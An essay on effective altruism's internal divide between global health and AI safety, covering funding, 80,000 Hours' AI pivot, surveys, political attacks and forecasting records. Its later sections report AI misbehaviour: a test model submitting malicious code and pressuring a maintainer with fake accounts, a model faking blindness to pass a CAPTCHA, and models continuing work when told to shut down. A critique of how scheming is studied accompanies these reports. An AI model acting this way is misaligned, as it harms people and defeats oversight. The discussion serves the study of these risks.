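The funder was willing to pay people who disagreed with it. It is harder to tell whether it was as willing to be persuaded, because the judges would have finished the contest with much the same views if those views were well-founded or if the judges were closed-minded.

Some people have earned respect for critical posts that won no prize. Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute was very popular on LessWrong, and when Dave complained about student groups, MacAskill admitted that he felt some of the same pressures. Garfinkel used his own name when he challenged Yudkowsky's authority. These cases show that open dissent can go well, but they include only people who decided to speak.

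Funders who back several worldviews also make dissent less risky. Someone who stops believing that AI is the top priority can still find work that Coefficient Giving pays for, on malaria or farm animals. Its leaders also disagree publicly. When it announced the $1 billion for global health, Coefficient Giving noted that Berger and Otis Reid, who leads its global health work, expect advanced AI to arrive at different times. Berger saw the grants as a modest extra form of worldview diversification, while Reid thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already included that benefit.

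This protection is weaker for a specialist. An AI safety researcher who comes to doubt the danger can't easily become an expert on malaria, and most of the people who decide on AI grants take the danger seriously. To fund projects faster, Coefficient Giving now usually requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant, so an applicant's prospects can depend on what two people think of them. Coefficient Giving wants global health to depend less on any single funder, partly to reduce groupthink. That reasoning applies even more strongly to AI safety, where Coefficient Giving still provides over half of the philanthropic money.

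## The divide between global health and AI work

Coefficient Giving funds malaria nets and AI safety through separate teams, and neither team has to share the other's priorities. Student groups, conferences and careers services can't separate the causes as easily. A student group has one free evening a week, a conference has one main stage, and a careers service has one front page, so giving more time or space to AI leaves less for other causes.

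Global health has never depended on effective altruism the way AI safety has. A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, or about 0.6 percent of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. AI safety has only recently built enough institutions of its own, such as student groups and training programmes, to be able to leave the movement.

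Career advice has divided too. 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI, Animal Advocacy Careers concentrates on animals, and Probably Good, a smaller organisation, advises on many causes. EA Global, the EA Forum and the standard introductory course still cover all of these causes.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also published research and advice on many others. In March 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.

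80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains the decision. Staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws for it, so people who started soon could still influence those laws. The organisation also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well, and wanted to fix that first.

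80,000 Hours would therefore do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and probably publish no new articles on other subjects for the foreseeable future. Older articles stayed online, though less prominently, and the job board set a higher bar for roles outside AI. About 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and staff expected the share to reach about 80 percent over the next two years. Some work on pandemics still qualified, because staff would judge a project by how much it helped AI go better, not by how much it was about AI. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet and still didn't think everyone should work on AI.

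Much of the opposition in the comments on 80,000 Hours' forum announcement came from people who already took AI risk seriously. One of them, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to back only one cause. Another, Rocky, was excited by the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it, since nobody could quickly rebuild a careers service that people had trusted for years. Rocky added that if AGI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

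The co-founder of a French organisation that promotes effective giving discovered EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good. This person would have skipped a website about AI, yet gave more to AI than to any other cause in 2024. A narrower site could therefore miss some people who would come to support AI safety. Suppose a general site persuades 10 of every 100 readers to work on AI, and an AI site persuades 20. The AI site would recruit fewer people if it attracted less than half as many readers. 80,000 Hours accepted that its audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new people, including older ones who respond more to urgency.

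Staff had considered a separate website and hadn't ruled it out, but a new site would need years to build an audience. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, wrote that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Nick Laing, one of the sharpest critics, replied that it brought a great many people into EA whatever its purpose was.

Laing also thought the announcement was tone deaf. He expected it to feel like a "kick in the teeth" to people in global health and animal welfare, and for the first time he disagreed with the position of one of the movement's leading organisations. Bowerman apologised and mentioned having come to EA through global health. A newcomer wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the decision might be justified, but was wary because the community had so little say in it.

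The effective altruism group at the University of Chicago used to end its introductory course by asking students to sign up for 80,000 Hours' career advice. One organiser had already felt uncomfortable presenting the advice as neutral, and now expected the group to send students elsewhere. Another commenter thought the situation had improved, because advisers with strong views should state them and let people decide whether to come. Students who know an adviser's views can allow for them, but they still need somewhere else to go, and Laing called the alternatives "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours.

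Geoffrey Miller objected from the opposite direction. He doubted there was any safe way to build AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping it. He thought sending idealistic graduates to AI companies had made the companies look responsible without slowing them down. The 80,000 Hours staff were more hopeful than Miller that AI could be made safe, but less hopeful that the world could be persuaded to stop building AGI.

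Whether 80,000 Hours had a duty to include other causes depends partly on how easily someone could replace it. One commenter argued that the EA Forum and university groups are close to natural monopolies, so whoever runs them has a duty to share them, whereas anyone can set up a careers service. Members could then stop treating 80,000 Hours' priorities as a guide to the community's. The commenter seems right about the duty, but a newcomer who finds the best-known site first won't know that it no longer represents the whole movement.

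The decision also rested on a forecast that could be wrong. 80,000 Hours had cited Metaculus, a prediction website whose forecast for AGI had moved from the late 2050s to 2030 in three years. A critic objected that an AI could meet the question's conditions by passing a few tests, one of which involved assembling a model car. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre measure, and said he had cited it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to a broad focus if investment or progress in AI fell below a stated level by 2030. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but set a fairly high threshold for changing course. Progress since then has been fast, which makes the bet on timing look better but doesn't show whether the other causes could do without the careers service.

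### The Centre's promise to put principles first

The Centre for Effective Altruism had made the opposite choice seven months earlier. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), Zachary Robinson, its new chief executive, promised to promote a way of thinking rather than one cause. Its principles include impartiality, attention to scale, recognition of trade-offs, and a "scout mindset", which means trying to see what is true rather than defend what one already believes.

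Robinson's main reason was that people who share these principles but reach different conclusions are useful to each other. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards, and the two groups would probably not have met without EA. A malaria campaign can recruit people to work on malaria, but it gives them little reason to ask whether malaria is the best problem to work on.

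Robinson had changed his own mind this way. A friend tried for years, without success, to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA. Robinson thought the field was a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. Then he joined Open Philanthropy, worked on global health and farm animals, and spent many hours talking with colleagues who worried about AI. It mattered to him that many were vegans who gave 10 percent of their income to the global poor, not just engineers hoping to get rich.

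This is a good argument for a mixed community, at least for anyone who wants more people to take AI seriously. It also shows how trust can lead people to give an argument more time. It was sensible for Robinson to listen longer to people who donated to the poor, because their donations were evidence of good faith, though not of how dangerous AI is.

The Centre still has to choose what to present on stage. At EA Global in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered topics relevant to every cause, such as career skills. The split Robinson gave for the rest works out as follows.

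| Main-stage content at EA Global, 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 43% |
| Matters common to all causes | 33% |
| Global health and development | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 10% |

In 2024 the Centre also devoted its San Francisco area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities, but the 2025 conference there had no such theme. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, and worried that it sometimes got too much.

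He rejected matching the content to members' priorities in surveys. In his view, the Centre exists to benefit the world, and members are its team rather than its customers. The Centre has instead deferred partly to heavily engaged people in key roles. Robinson saw a danger in this. If the leaders surveyed favour existential risk, the organisers may invite more people who work on it to the next leaders' meeting, and support for it will be stronger in the next survey.

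A commenter on Robinson's post thought funders were part of the same loop, because the work the Centre can get funded affects who wants to work there, and its staff then choose which experts to trust. At the 2023 leaders' meeting, invitees rated how much their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy's priorities, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The commenter proposed that nobody should judge community builders by which causes their members choose. Under this rule, a funder that wants more people working on existential risk could still pay for that, but would have to call it existential risk recruitment.

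When 80,000 Hours changed course, Robinson's chief of staff replied that it and the Centre for Effective Altruism were applying the same principles but had drawn different conclusions. He was sad to lose 80,000 Hours' help with the wider movement, but thought the Centre could fill some of the gaps. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, the Centre recommitted itself to putting principles first and called this "a doubling down on the status quo". Under that status quo, the movement is open to every cause, and AI safety is the most prominent.

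### How many members object

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked members of the effective altruism community how satisfied they were with it. The 398 people who answered rated it 6.77 out of 10 on average, slightly below the 6.99 recorded just after FTX collapsed. Of them, 304 also gave reasons for being dissatisfied.

| Complaint | Called it very important |
|---|---|
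| How the community prioritises causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, fairness and inclusion | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

The percentages are shares of the 304 people who answered the question. Most of the complaints about prioritising causes were about AI, so adding the two percentages would count many people twice. Sixteen percent of 304 is about 49 people, or 12 percent of everyone who took the survey. The question invited complaints, and those who answered it were less satisfied than the others, so other members may have had the same objection without writing it down, or none at all. The emphasis on AI was a real grievance for a minority, but it was one of several.

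Later data suggest that people who favour global health are somewhat less satisfied but about as likely to expect to stay involved. In the EA Survey of 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. People who rated AI risk as a higher priority tended to be more satisfied. For global health, satisfaction was highest among people who gave it a middling priority and lower among those who gave it top priority. *EA Survey 2022* had found a similar pattern, with supporters of longtermist causes more satisfied than supporters of near-term ones. But people's expectations of still being involved in three years hardly varied with how they rated either AI or global health.

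People who had already left effective altruism couldn't answer the 2024 survey, which came before 80,000 Hours changed its focus. The results show how satisfaction varied with people's priorities but don't rank their complaints, so nobody can tell from them whether the objection to AI has become more common.

Individual accounts illustrate the lower satisfaction. One EA Forum user reported that people in global health sometimes told them at EA Global that they weren't sure they still belonged there. Another, before applying to a first conference, in Boston, asked the organisers whether it would be worthwhile for someone who could contribute only to global health. The organisers estimated that about 10 percent of attendees would work in that area, and aimed to devote about 15 percent of the content to it. The applicant found this encouraging enough, but would have doubted the trip was worthwhile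 with half as many global health attendees. A small group can therefore keep shrinking, because each person who stays away due to its size makes it smaller for the next person deciding whether to attend.

Members can also overestimate how much AI dominates the movement. In the 2023 discussion of *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, someone recalled hearing that only about 10 percent of Open Philanthropy's money went to non-longtermist causes. Others pointed out that these causes had always received most of its budget. The person's better point was that funders of community building favour longtermist work.

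Commenters there disagreed about whether that was justified. One argument in favour was that AI safety gains more from recruiting committed members, because it needs people who can work out for themselves what to do, whereas a malaria charity can pay people outside the movement to hand out nets. The opposing argument was that a group could encourage students to earn money and donate it, which is what global health most needs. Another commenter warned that if recruiters concentrate on existential risk because recruitment helps it most, the community will fill with people who prioritise it, and this may later look like a judgment about which cause is best.

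### Whether AI safety should have its own movement

In the same discussion, MacAskill proposed that AI safety should have its own movement because he feared it would "end up eating EA". He was very worried about AI himself and wanted more resources for AI safety. With a separate movement, he thought, EA could ask how to do the most good and offer several answers, "rather than one increasingly common answer". He thought that would be especially valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case for it proved wrong in some important way.

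An organiser who had come to AI safety through EA's principles objected strongly, arguing that if the principles lead people to AI, pushing them out for reaching that conclusion would go against the principles. The organiser thought EA should be proud of noticing AI early, and should protect itself by investing more in teaching people how to compare causes. Someone else feared that separate conferences would expose each side to less disagreement. A third commenter questioned whether AI safety should be a movement, since most people in global health simply do their jobs, and a field without a movement may be less prone to groupthink.

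Invitees to the leaders' meeting later that year answered questions about several forms of separation on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

| Proposal | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who aren't into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas | 5.4 |
| Leading universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
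| EA Global conferences should each cover particular causes | 3.1 |

On average, these leaders wanted recruiting for AI safety to leave out EA, but they didn't want recruiting for EA to leave out AI safety. There is a case for both preferences, since an engineer can work on AI safety without caring about malaria charities, and an honest introduction to EA has to mention its members' biggest concern. But together they give AI safety two ways to recruit people, directly and through EA, while global health has only the second and shares it with AI safety.

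By 2025 much of the separation had happened, and MacAskill thought it had gone too far. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which began as a memo for that year's leaders' meeting, describes two attitudes he disagreed with. Some people in AI safety regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that had done its job by pointing them to AI. Others wanted it to return to global health, animals and giving. MacAskill proposed that EA take on the wider problem of how society will cope with AGI, alongside its existing causes. That work includes preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, deciding whether AI systems can have interests or rights, and limiting AI's power to persuade.

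MacAskill argued that these problems are at least as important as AI safety, and that far fewer people work on them. An AI safety researcher can join an established fellowship and may earn around $1 million a year at a company, while someone campaigning in public earns much less and attracts more hostility. He suggested giving these newer areas at least 30 percent of course content and devoting about half of the movement's public debate online to the transition to AGI. Global health would remain, and people in it could ask how to make sure the world's poor benefit from AI.

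He also thought that replacing EA student groups with AI safety groups was probably a mistake, at least on the present scale. A typical member is about 20 and needs about three years to start contributing usefully to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, which is late if AGI arrives by 2030. The other problems will still matter after that, and students have more time than most people to think about strange new questions. The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety groups were benefiting from a surge of interest that EA groups would miss. He preferred to have both groups on a campus, with joint events.

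MacAskill's two proposals both aim to keep EA from becoming a recruiting service for AI safety, but they would affect someone who joined because of malaria very differently. The first would have given other causes more room, while the second would fill much of that room with further questions about AI. MacAskill worried that "principles-first" could become an excuse for keeping the same old causes.

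Laing answered that a movement doesn't need a constant supply of new ideas to do good. GiveWell had just raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its highest total, and campaigns against factory farming were making progress. Laing also argued that building organisations takes decades, and that people who keep moving to the next cause waste what they have built. MacAskill replied that the aim is to do the most good, not just a lot, and that movements often lose much of their potential by becoming attached to old priorities. Both arguments apply to AI safety, since its specialists would also lose a lot by switching causes.

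### Forgetting to compare

A longtime member took the worry further in an essay warning that the movement's soul was in trouble. In the member's view, people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and they have stopped asking whether it is the best way to do good because they consider the question settled. The member saw 80,000 Hours' new strategy as the clearest sign of this change.

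The essay opens with a partly fictional retreat for what used to be an EA group. Only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian; the essayist would once have expected about 70 percent. After a talk about earning money to give away, people asked the questions a group of strangers might ask. The essayist had also met impressive graduates of an AI safety course who seemed not to know that anyone worried about extinction. The course had attracted them with a broad list of risks, such as discrimination and copyright infringement, and they hadn't taken in the risk its founders presumably cared about most.

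"AI safety" covers work of very different value, so someone who forgets why they chose it may end up doing work that does little good. A reader of the essay described three ways this might happen. An organisation can keep gathering influence and never use it. It can hire outsiders for their connections until they outnumber the people who remember the original purpose. Or its staff, once respected by effective altruists for reducing existential risk, may find that officials and journalists respect them for other things. To prevent this, the essayist suggests regularly explaining why an AI project matters more than preventing a child's death or the suffering in a factory farm.

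Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at something more specific than "the good". This is true of global health too, where a charity that hands out bed nets doesn't keep reconsidering whether to work on malaria. But an AI organisation that has drifted from its purpose may not notice for years, because its results are much harder to measure, so it needs people who will ask whether it has drifted more than a global health charity does.

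### The attacks of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the American government attacked the effective altruism movement. According to The New Republic, the conflict began when the Department of Defense published a seemingly unprompted post calling for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". An AFP report in Khaleej Times connects the hostility to a series of warnings about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, described organisations with ties to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants stricter regulation. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult".

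People in AI already had reasons to avoid the EA label. In Rethink Priorities' survey after FTX collapsed, 31 percent of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. When 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, one commenter noted that many organisations were distancing themselves from EA to protect their reputations, and thought the label unhelpful for anyone who wanted governments to listen. Dario Amodei, whom AFP describes as a key figure in the movement's early days, also distances himself from it. The attacks give AI researchers another reason to drop the label, because they may face less hostility while doing the same work.

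Global health organisations have their own reason to distance themselves from AI work. The administration's dispute with EA is mainly about AI regulation, and a malaria charity has nothing to gain from it. Robinson reminded AFP that global health has long received more money than AI, which somewhat distances the movement from that dispute without disowning AI safety.

Critics don't respect these distinctions, however. The remark about shrimp targets animal welfare, and The New Republic, which opposes the administration, criticises the reasoning behind global health work. It compares a programme that helps former prisoners find work, at $10,000 a week, with mosquito nets that could save as many as eight lives for the same money, and finds it troubling that anyone would call the programme immoral on those grounds. GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life puts the figure nearer two, but the magazine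 objects to making the comparison at all. That objection would also apply to a global health movement with no connection to AI.

MacAskill had argued a year earlier that trying to protect EA's brand was hopeless. The left disliked the movement's billionaires, the right disliked its support for regulating AI, and much of the technology industry blamed it for Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. Since EA would be controversial anyway, he wanted members to be open about their connection to it and stop playing down its interest in AI. That advice is harder to follow for people who need meetings with officials than for a philosopher.

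The movement has publicly responded more by explaining itself than by retreating. Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand them sincerely, and that the attention was a chance to describe them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA has no leader, even though this means its story sometimes goes untold. At EA Global in New York that October, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Losing the label would matter little if most members saw it that way, but people also use it to find each other, so members who hide it from hostile officials also hide it from students who might have joined.

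### What each side would lose

A complete break would barely affect global health as a field, but the charities that EA donors favour could lose more. MacAskill expects hundreds of people to have very large sums to give away as the value of AI companies rises, which would bring billions of dollars in new donations. Donors who know people working on malaria seem more likely to give some of that money to malaria work than donors who meet only AI researchers. Global health supporters would also lose their best chance to persuade people who are choosing a career and haven't yet settled on AI.

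AI safety would lose recruits like Robinson and the French donor, who came for other reasons and changed their minds. It can increasingly replace them with people who come straight from computer science, but critics would be harder to replace. A colleague who accepts the same principles, has read the same arguments and still works on malaria gives people a reason to keep checking the case for working on AI risk, and is harder to dismiss than an official who wants less regulation. This benefit depends on the two groups arguing with each other, and most of it is already lost if they go to different talks at the same conference.

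The global health and AI sides can separate a good deal and still debate priorities. Specialist student groups, training programmes and funding teams let people do their work without debating its importance every week, and joint events can keep the debate going. But someone has to compare the causes, and both sides have tended to leave that to others. Leaders at the 2023 meeting wanted about 8 percent of the movement's resources to go to working out which causes matter most. Two years later, MacAskill wrote that very few people were looking for new priorities, because almost everyone was busy with the cause they had already chosen.

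## Has the community's influence made beliefs more accurate?

Whether AI deserves so much of the movement's attention depends partly on whether the people who worried about it early were right. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews warned that AI was distracting effective altruism from the world's poor, but in 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong.

### A critic changes his mind

Matthews attended the 2015 EA Global conference and wrote about it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming. But its members were mostly white, male and in the technology industry, and he suspected that computer scientists had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI.

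When he objected that AI safety work might achieve nothing, they cited the 10^52 people who might live in the future. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints his answer, a version of Pascal's mugging in which a wizard wants $10 for a spell to prevent extinction. He also thought nobody could estimate the effect of a donation precisely enough, since $1,000 saves 10^35 lives in expectation if it lowers the risk by 10^-17, but practically nobody if it lowers the risk by 10^-65.

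Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10^-65 isn't a believable estimate of anything. He put it at about the chance that a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hit the same person in one second, combined with two lottery wins and a tied presidential election. His argument rules out 10^-65 as an estimate of the chance that a donation helps. However, the chance of doing harm, which Duffy's model included, could still cancel out much of the benefit.

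Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* pointed out that the median AI researcher at the time expected even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. Rob Wiblin's *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* disputed the remark about computer scientists. The early believers were more often mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, and Wiblin was studying genetics and economics when he first became worried about AI.

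Matthews disclosed when he retracted his criticism that he now works for Coefficient Giving, which spends heavily on AI safety, so he has a professional reason to think well of the field. In 2015 he had assumed that if AI were about to transform the world, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he believed, or less interested in trying. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but he thought imagining a machine that outsmarted people took too many leaps.

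He has replaced these rules of thumb with what he calls a blunt one, which is to put much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30 percent annual economic growth, but now he listens, though he starts out extremely sceptical.

Carey's figure suggests that Matthews could have learned a different lesson. In January 2015, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. In surveys, AI researchers said human-level AI was quite likely within a few decades. A journalist who had relied on those answers would have avoided much of the mistake without trusting effective altruists.

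The retraction is also narrow. Matthews says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, but he doesn't endorse any particular estimate of the danger. People can easily confuse the claims that AI would advance fast, that it would be dangerous, and that the community can reduce the danger. One reader of the retraction, who had expected AI to come to nothing, now accepted that the community had been right about progress but still doubted that its work had made anyone safer.

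### The record on speed

Early AI forecasts by people close to the movement were poor. Yudkowsky, for example, once expected superhuman AI by about 2010. More recent forecasts have been more accurate, and people have recorded enough of them, with dates, to score their accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 questions from its 2022 persuasion tournament that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

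The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On the gold medal question, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. The experts, many of whom had attended an EA meetup, were more accurate than the superforecasters, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25.

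A later survey comes closer to testing how well people who worry about AI predict its progress. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its followers to forecast the next year's progress. The 421 respondents weren't a sample of effective altruists, but three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

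| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
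| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of test scores. But while the survey was still new, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 percent on the mathematics problems, which made a high final score easier to foresee. Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and they expected public concern to grow much more than it did. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so one year of results doesn't show which group is right about the longer term.

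Cotra, whose views on timelines many members have relied on, finished third. She published her misses, which included overestimating nearly every test score and predicting about $17 billion in revenue. For 2026, she thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and she expected about four in five of her predictions of this kind to hold. Although she was one of the best forecasters in this group, she was too cautious about mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

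The movement's most closely watched forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and transforms the world within a few years. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so the team expected actual progress to be slower. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year's worth took about 18 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

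The authors were assessing their own work, but other people have reached similar conclusions. In spring 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were still emerging or too early to test. Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the authors' models, predicted slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, they thought many of its predictions looked close to reality.

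In another well-known forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected human-level AI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum user judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade away, clearly wrong.

People outside the movement have also made good forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who thought AI would probably produce world-class mathematicians within a year. His forecast was somewhat early, but closer than Cotra's. The movement's influence still probably made its members' beliefs about the speed of AI progress more accurate. A member who picked up the community's view in 2015 was closer to the truth than Matthews, and one who picked it up in 2022 was probably closer than the typical superforecaster.

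### The record on danger

Being right about how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee being right about what it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. Nobody can yet build a track record of predicting extinction, so the evidence has to come from how AI systems behave now.

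Some of that evidence is alarming. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The Institute reported no resulting harm. It tested the model with internet access and without cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had quite the same system. According to an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI scrapped a release in September after the model appeared too dangerous in testing.

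People may also have worried too little about misuse. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did so because models had become useful to people without expert training.

Other evidence is more reassuring, at least for now. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. METR has close ties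 to the community, which might incline it to see danger, so its agreement that the risk was low is somewhat stronger evidence.

These findings support the prediction that AI systems would sometimes deceive people and do harm while pursuing a task. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose incidents like the one in July are three times as likely if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent should raise it to about 3 percent, and someone who put it at 25 percent should raise it to 50. Their estimates would then be further apart than before, even though both people treated the evidence correctly.

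### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute questioned how well the field gathers evidence of this kind (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers don't want, and compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

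Washoe, a chimpanzee whom two researchers raised almost as their child, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast who hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But Terrace recorded every session, and the videos showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. When Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

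Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. People often repeat a story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. They seldom add that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, a model gave wrong answers after researchers instructed it to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

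The wording of a scenario can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. When researchers tell a model both to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps working. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, but that wouldn't alarm anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues attribute some of the weak methods to the fact that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expects very powerful AI soon. Genuine concern may lead these researchers to read too much into odd AI behaviour, and groupthink is a constant risk. The paper documents the weak methods well but doesn't test this explanation. A test would need to check whether researchers outside the community make the same mistakes less often when they study something equally exciting.

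The critics say they want stricter methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They praise an Anthropic experiment that compared two nearly identical situations, only one of which gave the model reason to expect retraining. They also concede that their analogy between AI and chimpanzees fails in one important way, because AI, unlike chimpanzees, keeps getting more capable. A claim about scheming that went beyond the evidence in 2024 could therefore be true of a model released in 2026.

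The Institute's study of the July incident shows the improvement they had asked for. Its researchers replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only playing a part in a story. However, the model may not have believed the researchers. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested.

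### Habits that help and habits that harm

The best argument for the community's way of forming beliefs is that it considered a strange idea when few others would. One researcher who has published dozens of papers on energy reports that it is much harder to find journals that will take unfamiliar ideas about AI and other global risks. An idea that no journal will print can still get hundreds of comments on a forum. Most strange ideas are wrong, so a community this open also needs a good way to discard the wrong ones.

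Public forecasting can help with that. Anyone who wants to argue with Cotra can look up the forecasts she got wrong, and the *Situational Awareness* scorecard lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* team drifted towards slower forecasts during 2025 and reversed in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's move towards slower forecasts for most of a year is evidence that they were not just defending a fast scenario.

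*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* makes a more personal case. Its author, a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought, used to wonder whether members had adopted the movement's main ideas by imitating each other. Most of that doubt went away after the blogger got to know the movement's leading thinkers. MacAskill would immediately raise strong objections to arguments the blogger had thought about for days. Toby Ord had produced the best arguments against an imminent explosion in AI's abilities, even though he thought one was reasonably likely.

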